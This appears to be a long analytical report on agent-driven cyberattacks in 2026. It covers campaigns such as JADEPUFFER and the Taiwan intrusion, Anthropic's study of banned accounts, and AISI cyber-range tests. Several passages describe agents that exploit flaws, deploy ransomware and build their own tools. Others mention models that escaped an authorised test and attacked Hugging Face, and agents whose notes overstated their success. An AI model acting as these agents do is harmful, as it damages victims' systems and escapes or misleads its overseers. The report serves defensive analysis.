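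Sysdig's *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the operator returned to the same Langflow server after the first report came out, with ransomware built to target AI models and training data. The operator can recover this ransomware's keys, so a paying victim could in principle get the files back. Nobody outside the operation knows whether a person or a model wrote the ransomware.

The agent again repaired its own failures, going through several versions of a script in about five and a half minutes. But Clark mentions text planted on the server for attackers to read, so the server was probably a decoy. If so, the operator went back to it after its owner had published a report about it, which suggests that the operator wasn't supervising the agents very closely.

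### Where people did the decisive work

On 30 July, Unit 42 described a human operator who is easily mistaken for another fully automated attacker. The operator, known as knaithe or KnYuan, speaks Chinese and, Unit 42 believes with moderate confidence, works from Zhuhai in southern China. A configuration mistake exposed the operator's whole workspace, including target lists and session logs. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, an agent built on the open-source project Hermes Agent and a DeepSeek model searched for vulnerable systems on its own, and the logs included unattended attempts to exploit them.

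The operator achieved the confirmed results by exploiting the flaws manually, stealing data from three organisations' network devices and gaining the ability to run commands on 11 other systems. The automated part covered reconnaissance and some attempts at entry. By contrast, the agents gained access in the Cairn campaign that Unit 42 reported in November.

Tenable also covers a campaign against the Taiwanese government in which agents had more freedom. Between 1 and 4 July, the agents started from one government website, mapped 21 connected systems, got into 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records. They then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack, but the account of the agents' decisions comes only from Dream Security, a company that analysed a recovered archive.

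In Dream Security's best example of an independent decision, the agents found the public documentation for the government's login system and reviewed the sample code that came with it. That review led to no confirmed break-in, and the attackers got in through flaws that standard testing would have found. Kevin Surace, who runs the security company TokenCore, called the campaign only "near-autonomous" because people had chosen the targets, set the objectives and assembled the software.

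| Case | Who chose the targets | Who built the system | Who handled failures | Who used the proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exploit_agent | Unknown | A Russian speaker, possibly with a chatbot's help | The system, if Google is right that nobody intervened | Unknown |
| Six-hour campaign | Unknown; agents scanned by prepared playbooks | The attacker, with a coding chatbot | Agents | Unknown |
| Sysdig's May case | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear | Unknown |
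| JADEPUFFER | A person | A person | The agent | Nobody, as far as Sysdig could tell |
| Unit 42's July case | The operator, apparently, from target lists | The operator, from a public project | The operator, in the confirmed break-ins | Unknown |
| Taiwan | A person at first, then agents within the campaign | A person, from two public projects | Agents | Unknown |

Agents have advanced most in handling failures. The firewall attacker couldn't do this, and an attack stops when failures aren't handled. The last column is nearly empty because investigators rarely see what happens to stolen data. Using that data may be most of the human work that remains, since someone still has to find a buyer, negotiate a ransom or read the personnel files.

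### Which attack was first

Google changed its assessment several times in seven months. In April, Sandra Joyce, who leads its threat intelligence work, said that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale had not yet been widely observed, according to Mitchell's *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (2026). In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the company's first case of a zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. At the end of October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) still described "highly-automated intrusions". Seventeen days later, Google published *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), which also promotes the company's AI security products.

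The two main claims, Sysdig's in July and Google's in November, mostly concern different stages of an intrusion. JADEPUFFER's agent worked alone from the break-in to the ransom note. It entered through a known flaw, which the US government had listed as exploited in May 2025. exploit_agent worked at an earlier stage, finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it, and Google hasn't claimed that it ran an extortion. Both companies can therefore be right that their case was the first of its kind. Together, the two systems would cover most of an intrusion, but neither investigation found an attack in which agents did all of it.

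Sysdig's description of JADEPUFFER as "end-to-end" is accurate only if choosing the victim and obtaining the database password do not count as part of the operation. exploit_agent may have chosen its own victims by searching for unpatched sites, but the apparent preference for French sites suggests that somebody had narrowed the search.

The Cairn campaign against online shops, which began in late September, is closely comparable to Google's case, which Google dates to roughly the same months. In both, agents found and exploited weaknesses with very little direction. Riley reports that Google sees Cairn and PentAGI as automating separate steps of an intrusion. That may be true of the aerospace and Asian cases Google's analysts examined, but Snorre found more extensive automation on the shop campaign's panels. The clearest difference between the shop campaign and Google's case is that exploit_agent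 watches for new patches and makes its own exploits from them, so nobody has to give it a task for each target.

NotPetya ran without a person in 2017, so these attacks could be firsts only among those that used AI. Each "first" is also only the first that somebody caught. Tenable quotes Trey Ford describing the Taiwanese attack as "the first one we've heard about", but agents had been inside Mexican government networks months earlier.

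### Speed and traces

Google's analysts found that autonomous frameworks give up stealth for speed. An unrestricted agent tries one thing after another, and its attempts leave records. JADEPUFFER's agent also wrote code comments about which databases were most valuable and why it was deleting them. Clark thinks these comments help defenders, who can read an attacker's intentions instead of guessing at them.

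The records can show clearly what an attacker did, but they help stop an attack only if someone reads them before it ends. In Sysdig's May case, copying the database took less than two minutes. Riley describes a campaign against PaperCut's print-management software. It hit hundreds of organisations four days after the disclosure of two flaws that attackers could use together. The attackers are thought to have used language models to write their exploits, and in one network they gained control of the central administrator's account within minutes.

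Even a fast attack can look legitimate to outsiders, as in the six-hour campaign, where the traffic came from the first victim's own systems. The known cases probably also overrepresent careless operators, since Google and Unit 42 both found theirs on exposed systems. ZeroFox, a company that monitors criminal forums, had seen no packaged kits for agent-run attacks on sale when it assessed JADEPUFFER, and considered the agents' code too unreliable to produce working extortion demands. It expected the next such attack to come from another little-known group rather than an established ransomware gang. An established gang would have more to lose if an agent drew attention, and more reason to make it work quietly before using it.

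## What large samples of misuse show

The campaigns described so far are selected cases. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a broader sample, applying the same method to 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, had banned. Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare attacks, and few used it to move around inside a victim's network.

### The 832 accounts

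Anthropic banned the accounts between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated systems or investigators had connected them with malicious cyber activity. Guru and colleagues left out other accounts banned for the same reason in that period if they lacked enough detail to identify the attacker's techniques. They summarized each remaining account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summaries and matched them to the ATT&CK catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques.

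| What the attacker used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing attack capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening the victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

The percentages come from well-documented banned accounts, which are probably busier than banned accounts in general. The study also counts each account as one attacker, though a group can use several accounts.

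About 80 percent of the accounts misused Claude Code, but this does not show that agents carried out most of the attacks. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, so even if all 54 were Claude Code users, more than nine in ten of the Claude Code accounts did not use it for that purpose. Many of them presumably used it to write malicious programs. The 80 percent figure may also be too high for banned accounts as a whole, because the study required detailed records, and an agent that runs commands leaves a more detailed record than a chatbot.

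The 6.5 percent figure is good evidence that most misuse took place before a break-in, but it can't show how often agents take over once an attacker is inside a network. An attacker can use help with lateral movement only after getting in, and many of these attackers may never have got that far. If 100 of the 832 had broken in, the 54 would be more than half of those who could have used the help.

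### What the risk score measures

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, built from three parts:

$$\text{risk score} = \text{attacker's threat profile} + \text{model's contribution} + \text{impact}$$

The first part, the threat profile, covers matters such as intent and technical skill. The second is how much the model contributed to the harm the attacker asked for, and the third is the actual or potential harm that resulted.

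Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their parts because an attack fails if one necessary element is missing. Suppose an attacker gets 30 points for threat profile, 30 for the model's contribution, and zero for impact because investigators know of no victim. Multiplying these scores would give zero, although the attacker may have working malware. Adding them gives 60, so the account still gets attention. The total measures how concerned a defender should be, but, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

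The risk score was weakly correlated with technical skill. The correlation was 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. Squaring it shows that about 8 percent of the variation in risk was associated with skill. Skill was originally part of the score, so the researchers removed it before making this comparison. The score's correlation with the number of techniques used was similar, at 0.27. GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, had the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

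These results help in deciding which accounts to investigate first. An attacker who has a long list of techniques or seems the most expert isn't necessarily the most dangerous. Guru and colleagues go further and conclude that the attackers who get the most uplift from AI are not necessarily the more skilled ones. That may be true, but the score can't show it, because it doesn't include an estimate of what the attacker would have achieved without Claude. Suppose an expert and a novice both have Claude search a network for passwords. The expert could have done it alone in an hour, and the novice could not have done it at all. Claude did the same work for both, so this part of their scores could be identical, even though the novice received far more uplift.

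The measured correlation between skill and harm may also be too low. Investigators have to judge skill from a person's exchanges with Claude, which can mislead them, as the OALABS case showed. These errors push the correlation towards zero. How accounts are selected can also lower it. If Anthropic notices users who are either very skilled or very harmful, the unskilled users in its sample will be unusually harmful, which hides some of the relationship.

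The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker, but they also say it is among the activities with the highest weights in their scoring, so some of the gap results from the scoring method.

### The rise from 33 to 56 percent

Between the first and second six months of the study, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, but the mix changed slightly. Looking up the accounts on a victim's system became 8.9 percent more common and automated exfiltration 6.2 percent more common, while developing attack tools fell 12 percent and phishing fell 8.6 percent. Attackers who had used Claude mainly for preparation seem to have begun using it more during the attack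 itself.

Anthropic's detection also changed, and Guru and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the rise. It could explain all of it if Anthropic became about 2.5 times as likely to catch riskier attackers and no more likely to catch the rest. For example, 1,000 attackers might misuse Claude in each half-year, with 335 of them medium-risk or higher both times. If Anthropic catches 10 percent of both groups in the first half, 33.5 percent of the accounts it catches will be in the riskier group. If it then catches 25 percent of the riskier group and still only 10 percent of the rest, the share rises to about 56 percent, although the attackers haven't changed.

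To explain the whole increase, detection would have to become two and a half times better for the riskier accounts and no better for the others. That is a large improvement in half a year, so some of the increase is probably real. But better records could have a similar effect even if detection did not improve, because the study included only accounts that Anthropic knew enough about.

Claude also improved during the year. If an attacker made the same request in April and the following January, the later model could contribute more to the attack and raise the score. This would be a real increase in danger, but it wouldn't mean that attackers had become more ambitious. The rise also doesn't establish another of the study's main claims, that there were more attackers, because a share can go up while the number of attackers goes down.

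### Other collections, other denominators

Cisco Talos collected its session logs after attackers accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. Like other recovered files, the logs overrepresent careless attackers. But they cover several companies' products, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, so unlike Anthropic's sample, they aren't limited to misuse that one developer noticed.

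Cisco Talos sorted the activity into three kinds: writing malicious software, expanding criminal operations and looking for software flaws. It chose its published cases to illustrate the range of activity it found, so they don't show how common each kind is. Some of the people in the collection may not be attackers. At least one person in the third group appears to have been a legitimate researcher working within the written rules of a company's bug-bounty programme.

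Cisco Talos and Anthropic reached different but compatible conclusions about skill because they looked at different outcomes. Cisco Talos judged what attackers produced with AI, and concluded that their existing skill largely determines what they can achieve. Beginners got tools that worked but did little and were hard to improve, while experts built effective systems for breaking into networks or finding zero-days. Anthropic found that skill hardly predicted risk, since a beginner who asks Claude for something dangerous can get a high risk score even if the result is poor.

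One Turkish-speaking attacker in the collection had hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency, with as many as 582 connected at once. The attacker's servers contained many conversations with AI about repairing and managing systems, but Cisco Talos found none that directly linked AI to the mining software. Counts of "AI-enabled" attackers, such as CrowdStrike's, could easily include this attacker.

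Google's threat reports draw on the company's own research, misuse of Gemini, and investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response business. In February 2026, Google wrote that it had not yet seen state-backed groups achieve breakthrough capabilities with AI. Three months later, it described a move towards "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. Its evidence included a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to study known flaws and test exploits for them. This example doesn't show how many groups work this way.

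A pair of cases in the two reports suggests that some attackers had moved from trying out agent frameworks to using them in attacks. In February, Google described a Chinese group that told Gemini it was trying out HexStrike, one of the public frameworks, while planning tests against American targets. By May, Google had seen a suspected Chinese group deploy HexStrike and another agent framework against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The reports don't give the total number of intrusions, so they can't show whether AI's share was growing.

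*AI Security 2026* (2026), from the security company Sophos, uses observations from more than 625,000 organisations but doesn't estimate what share of the attacks on them involved AI. Sophos explains that AI assistance often leaves no trace in the data that security software collects, and that it is probably more common than any security company can prove. For example, a phishing email looks the same to a mail filter whether a person or a model wrote it.

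Sophos's best evidence came from an attacker who left a whole development system on a device inside a customer's network. About a dozen agents wrote and tested malware there, and the attacker later stole data and deployed ransomware. Sophos estimated that the agents had reduced weeks of work to days. In their notes, the agents reported near-universal success against security products, but the evidence did not fully support this. If the attacker had kept the system elsewhere, Sophos might have recorded only an ordinary ransomware case.

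In 2026, Verizon's annual breach report, which collects incidents from many organisations, included results from Anthropic's study. Guru and colleagues supplied Verizon with 11 months of data, then extended it to 12 months for their own publication. Agreement between the two publications on how attackers use Claude is therefore not independent confirmation. Although Verizon's report is about breaches, these figures are percentages of banned accounts.

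| Source | What it counts | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| Guru and colleagues | Techniques and risk levels | 832 banned Claude accounts with detailed records |
| Cisco Talos | Selected cases from exposed logs | No total; the cases illustrate a range |
| Google's threat reports | Selected cases of misuse and intrusion | No total |
| Verizon, on misuse of Claude | Techniques, from Anthropic's data | Banned accounts, not breaches |
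| Sophos | Individual cases in which AI left evidence | No measured share, despite 625,000 customers |

### The same events in several reports

Different reports sometimes describe the same AI-run attacks, so readers who count each report separately may overestimate the number of attacks. The 2025 espionage campaign appears in Anthropic's original account, in its study of banned accounts and in Sophos' report. Sophos' report also covers the breach of the Mexican agencies, months after other companies had published their findings on it.

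Accounts of an attack don't always classify it the same way. Sophos divides malicious uses of AI into three levels and puts the Mexican breach in the lowest, in which a person uses AI to produce something and then deploys it manually. Yet AI itself executed thousands of commands in that breach, and Sophos puts the espionage campaign, which worked in a similar way, in the highest level. A chart of attacks by level of autonomy would therefore depend on who sorted them.

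Some entries turn out not to be criminal attacks. Sophos notes that Verizon's report included PromptLock, which researchers had announced in 2025 as AI-powered ransomware but which was most likely an academic demonstration. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) mentions an agent's attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Cisco Talos attributes what is evidently the same incident to models that had escaped from an authorised test, so no criminal was behind it.

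Forlini supports the claim of a growing wave with experts' opinions and a few recent cases, chiefly the Cairn campaign against online shops. Reported cases would increase even if the number of attacks stayed the same, because journalists and security companies now look for AI in attacks they would once have described without mentioning it, and an AI-run attack is more likely to make the news than another stolen password. The experts may well be right anyway, since models have become much better at carrying out attacks.

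### Whether AI explains the rise in zero-days

A count of exploited flaws avoids some of these difficulties because it includes flaws whether or not the attacker used AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares the first eight months of 2026 with 2025. The first two rows below are monthly averages from Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). The third row is the difference between them, assuming that the total includes the zero-days.

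| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 | 71% |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 | 38% |
| Flaws exploited only after a patch was available | 2.5 | 7 | 180% |

The 38 percent rise in zero-days is substantial, although Woollacott calls it marginal. At 11 a month, the total for 2026 would be about 132, well above the 100 that Google Threat Intelligence Group counted in 2023, the 78 in 2024 and the 90 in 2025.

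Chance is an unlikely explanation too. A steady rate of 8 a month would produce about 64 zero-days in eight months, give or take about 8 (the square root of 64), but the actual number was about 88. This calculation assumes that zero-days turn up independently, but one group may use several together, which makes unusual totals somewhat more common.

It is much easier to show that the number of zero-days rose than to show that AI caused the rise. In May, Google attributed a zero-day exploit to AI for the first time, based on the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These are reasonable signs that a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. Google also thought it might have intervened before the criminals could use the exploit. Its definition of a zero-day requires malicious use, so this one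 may not be in the count.

Hultquist, Google's chief analyst, said there were probably many more AI-developed zero-days than the company could trace, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026). He is probably right, because an attacker can quickly delete comments that suggest a model wrote the code. But AI-developed exploits don't necessarily add to the total number of exploits, because an attacker who uses a model to find a flaw might have found it, or bought another, without the model.

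Better detection could also account for some of the rise. Google Threat Intelligence Group says its counts cover only the exploitation it tracks and change as investigators discover past incidents. If defenders use AI to examine more of their records, they will find zero-days they would previously have missed. Differences in counting rules matter less. Three organisations counted 398, 418 and 421 flaws in Microsoft's August release because they included different things (Brinqa, 2026), but that 6 percent gap is too small to explain a 38 percent rise.

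The larger proportional increase was in flaws that the software's maker had already fixed. *Google* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company attributes the overall growth to the rapid use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days", though zero-days still account for about 40 percent of the additional flaws in the table. Google says only that attackers may be using AI to study patches, as exploit_agent does.

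AI may also have increased the number of exploited flaws even if no attackers used it. Disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and researchers now use AI to find many of them. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that half of the flaws AI discovers would let an attacker run code on someone else's system. Greig describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that a security company's AI agent found on its own. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the announcement, and five more groups followed within the week. Those attackers may have written their exploits without AI. The flaw counts only once in Google's total, however many groups used it.

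## Controlled tests of multi-step attacks

Reports of misuse can't isolate what an agent does on its own, because investigators rarely see everything the attacker did. In a controlled test, researchers choose the model, the target and the budget, and can run the same attack many times. By December 2026, the strongest models were breaking into a UK government institute's hardest practice network in every attempt they completed, though nobody was defending the network.

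### From one puzzle to a network

A capture-the-flag challenge usually has one prepared system, and the solver knows it contains a weakness. A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines, most of which don't get an attacker any further into the network. The eight ranges built at Fudan University for *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) contain 156 internal machines, of which 43 lie on a route through the network and 113 are decoys. A password from one machine may be useful only on another that the agent reaches hours later.

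Models that do well on single tasks often fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors, according to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from a company that tests models for AI developers. Simple arithmetic explains part of this. If an attack has 32 steps, and an agent completes each with probability *p* and gets no second chance, then

$$\text{chance of completing the attack} = p^{32}$$

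An agent that succeeds at 90 percent of steps finishes the attack 3 percent of the time, while one that succeeds at 98 percent finishes 52 percent of the time. Real agents can retry, so this calculation is too pessimistic, but it shows how a modest gain in reliability at each step can turn a model that rarely finishes into one that often does.

### More steps for more money

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before and after release, built a cyber range called The Last Ones that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The network has four sections and about 20 machines, according to the news site The Decoder. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

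AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, averaged 1.7 steps on the corporate network, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, averaged 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased performance by up to 59 percent. A 59 percent increase would bring Opus 4.6 to about 15.6 steps, close to the average of 16 in Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*.

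The gains were roughly log-linear, which means that each tenfold increase in the budget added about the same number of steps. For Opus 4.6, with a budget of *B* tokens, this gives approximately

$$\text{average steps} = 9.8 + 5.8 \times \log_{10}\left(\frac{B}{10\ \text{million}}\right)$$

With a tenfold increase in budget, Opus 4.6's average rose from 9.8 to 15.6 of the 32 steps, or fewer than two steps per doubling. Even if that pattern held, the model would need several hundred times the larger budget to average all 32. AISI saw no plateau, and the person running the agent needed no technical skill to gain the extra steps. An unskilled attacker can therefore get further by paying more, but between 2024 and 2026 better models made a much larger difference than a tenfold budget.

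The steps also differ in how long they would take a human expert. The best run in that comparison completed 22 of the 32 steps (69 percent), which AISI estimated would take an expert 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack (43 percent). The remaining ten steps would take the expert about 48 minutes each on average, compared with about 16 minutes for the completed ones. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third.

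### Why 3 in 10 and 2 in 10 are the same result

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners, became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, and its average of 22 steps equaled the previous best single run. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10, according to gentic.news. The table gives exact 95 percent confidence intervals for these and later results. Each interval is the range of long-run success rates reasonably compatible with the observed runs.

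| Model and range | Complete runs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The intervals for GPT-5.5 and the original Mythos Preview overlap almost completely. Two models that each succeed in 25 percent of runs over the long term would still get different scores out of ten about four times in five. AISI would need roughly 290 runs of each model to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 20 percent from one of 30 percent. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later gave GPT-5.5's score as 3 in 10, which removed the difference between the two models' scores.

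The same caution applies to the newer version of Mythos Preview, although its score was twice the original's. The two versions had nine successes in 20 runs between them, and chance alone would produce a gap that large between equally good models more than a third of the time. The evidence of improvement is stronger on the industrial range, which no model had completed before the newer version did so in 3 of 10 runs.

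### Zero Energy

By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best results on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder. AISI had meanwhile been building harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the results for the hardest one, Zero Energy. The Last Ones has a planted route through a weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route, so the agents had to find weaknesses its designers didn't know about.

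*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months creating the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model on the older range, failed every time. In the spring, ten runs per model were too few to tell the models apart, but this difference is too large to be luck. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra were no better than Sol, all three failures in the 15 runs would be Sol's only once in 455 times. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

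GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, the "five hours" in the headlines, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some news coverage compared the five hours it took to break into the network with the five months spent building it, which are different tasks.

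The models' methods may matter more than their speed. They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. According to Thesis9, AISI had not previously seen this behavior in its ranges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar jump in different tests based on real systems, with GPT-6 Astra solving 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solving 34. The improvement is therefore not limited to one range, though GPT-6 Astra still failed most of Irregular's challenges.

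AISI ran the Astra models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public users. This measures capability well, but OpenAI's customers would not get the same results. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, however, can remove its safeguards. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Kimi's weights became public in November, so attackers had to wait about five months for a comparable model that they could run unsupervised.

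### How long a task agents can complete

Another way to measure progress is a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

If time horizons double every *d* months, a horizon that starts at *H*₀ grows after *t* months to

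$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the doubling time at roughly eight months, based on models released up to October 2025. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Data on software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

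Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends, but AISI's tasks were too easy to show by how much. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

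A long horizon doesn't guarantee success on a range, because the horizon is measured on separate puzzles. An agent with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily complete every 12-hour intrusion. The trend is good evidence that agents can persist with harder technical problems, while the ranges test whether they can combine the solutions.

### How much comes from the framework

AISI used a simple agent framework for its time-horizon tests, so the trend mostly reflects better models. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, instead kept the model the same and changed the framework. They ran their tests on MHBench, a set of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 3 of the 40 networks when it wrote its own commands and in 37 when it used their framework, Incalmo.

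In Incalmo, the model only chooses the next broad task, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional programs carry it out. Other software keeps track of the machines and passwords found so far and works out possible routes. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15.

Singer and colleagues counted a network as a success if the agent obtained at least one important machine or set of data in any of five trials. This test is lenient, since an attack that works in 30 percent of trials would pass it 83 percent of the time. But Incalmo succeeded in all five trials in 28 networks. It obtained everything of value in only nine.

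The researchers then removed parts of Incalmo to see which mattered. Without the broad tasks, none of ten models succeeded in any of the ten networks tested. With the broad tasks but without the records and suggested routes, the models succeeded in one to five fewer networks than with the full framework. Small models with Incalmo succeeded in nine of the ten networks, while larger models without it succeeded in two.

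This is strong evidence that a framework can matter more than the model, but much of what Incalmo supplied was human expertise. Its programs drew on a library of working exploits for known flaws, so the model never had to write or debug one. When Singer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.5 carry out all the tasks itself, it failed in all three networks they tried. The same team designed both the framework and the networks. Their results show that a 2025 model could plan an intrusion if dependable software did the rest, much as conventional scripts carried out the break-ins for SecFlow.

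Newer tests give the model a larger role. Singer and colleagues also tried CAI, the open framework described earlier, but it did not succeed in any of their ten networks. A year later, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of CAI with newer models on eight MHBench scenarios, and it captured 67 of 164 targets. On a separate practice network with 15 machines, CAI captured about half of the 27 targets with a leading model, but only one with a small model built to run on a company's own computers. CAI leaves much of the execution to the model, so it cannot make up for a weak one.

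Liu and colleagues tested complete products, as an attacker might use them. GPT-5.5 in Codex completed 31.7 percent of the tasks that follow a break-in, and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code completed 15.0 percent, not counting 12 trials in which it refused to continue. Two Chinese models, also in Claude Code, completed 11.4 and 12.2 percent. The three Claude Code results are close together, so Codex may have contributed to GPT-5.5's lead. But Liu and colleagues ran each model in only one program, so GPT-5.5 may equally be the better model.

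The framework probably matters less as models improve. On programming tasks, the best outside frameworks raised success rates by almost 40 percent in late 2024, and AISI has since seen signs that the gap is closing. The Astra models' ability to build their own tools on Zero Energy also suggests this. Testing every model in every framework would settle the question and show how much public frameworks such as Cairn add to a current model.

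### What the tests leave out

AISI says its earlier ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated security controls but still had no team that could notice the intruder and respond. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should include active defenders.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added defending agents to tests of multi-step attacks. These agents monitored the network, repaired weaknesses and responded during the attack. Attackers captured 41 to 100 percent of the targets or machines in undefended scenarios and 0 to 55 percent in defended ones. The most effective defence reduced captures from 100 percent to none on networks of 6 and 30 machines. On a simulated company network, the defender only slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and reduced compromised machines by 45 percent.

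These defenders had advantages that a real security team may lack. In one arrangement, a single agent fully controlled every machine and could change them all within minutes. Few companies would allow that without approval, because a mistake could stop the business. A smaller defending model locked itself out of the company network, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence. The tests show that a quick response can defeat a capable agent, but they give little evidence of how often organisations respond that quickly.

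Being detected also has no consequences for an agent in an AISI range. Liu and colleagues included decoy services and simulated defenders in some of their ranges, and the agents repeatedly triggered the decoys and left warnings in the logs. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the NCSC considered attacks by the models available in March 2026 noisy and fairly easy to detect. That assessment predates the Astra models. An agent that has learned to avoid detection could get the same score on Zero Energy as one that triggers every alert.

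The starting point matters too. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower begin with the attacker already inside the network. Agents on Zero Energy were supposed to start with less, but a configuration mistake gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but AISI treats the results as those of an attacker who already has a foothold. Thesis9 reports that the next version will test entry from outside separately.

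Liu and colleagues tested entry on its own, using 15 web applications with a total of 110 weaknesses. GPT-5.5 found and exploited 16.1 percent of the weaknesses in an average attempt. An attacker may need only one, and over three attempts GPT-5.5 found at least one weakness in 12 of the 15 applications. The proportion of successful entries would be lower than 12 in 15, because not every weakness would let an attacker into the network behind the application.

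Knowledge of the target also makes a large difference. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 specific hints about the weaknesses, its success rate rose from 16.1 to 33.0 percent on the web applications and from 31.7 to 46.3 percent inside the networks. Without hints, agents wasted effort on machines with no useful weakness. In one case they broke into a company's internal wiki but didn't search it properly for the passwords that led further. A planted route is a subtler hint, because it guarantees that a way through exists. Zero Energy had no planted route, but it also had no cloud systems or real users and was smaller than most company networks, so the agents had fewer ways in and less to search.

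Some test conditions make agents look less capable than they are. Liu and colleagues stopped each attempt after two hours, which would have cut off every successful run on Zero Energy before it succeeded. AISI's low token limits and simple framework similarly reduce the time horizons it measures. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", which is fair for that network, but an agent might do worse against a defended one.

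### Where tests and campaigns agree

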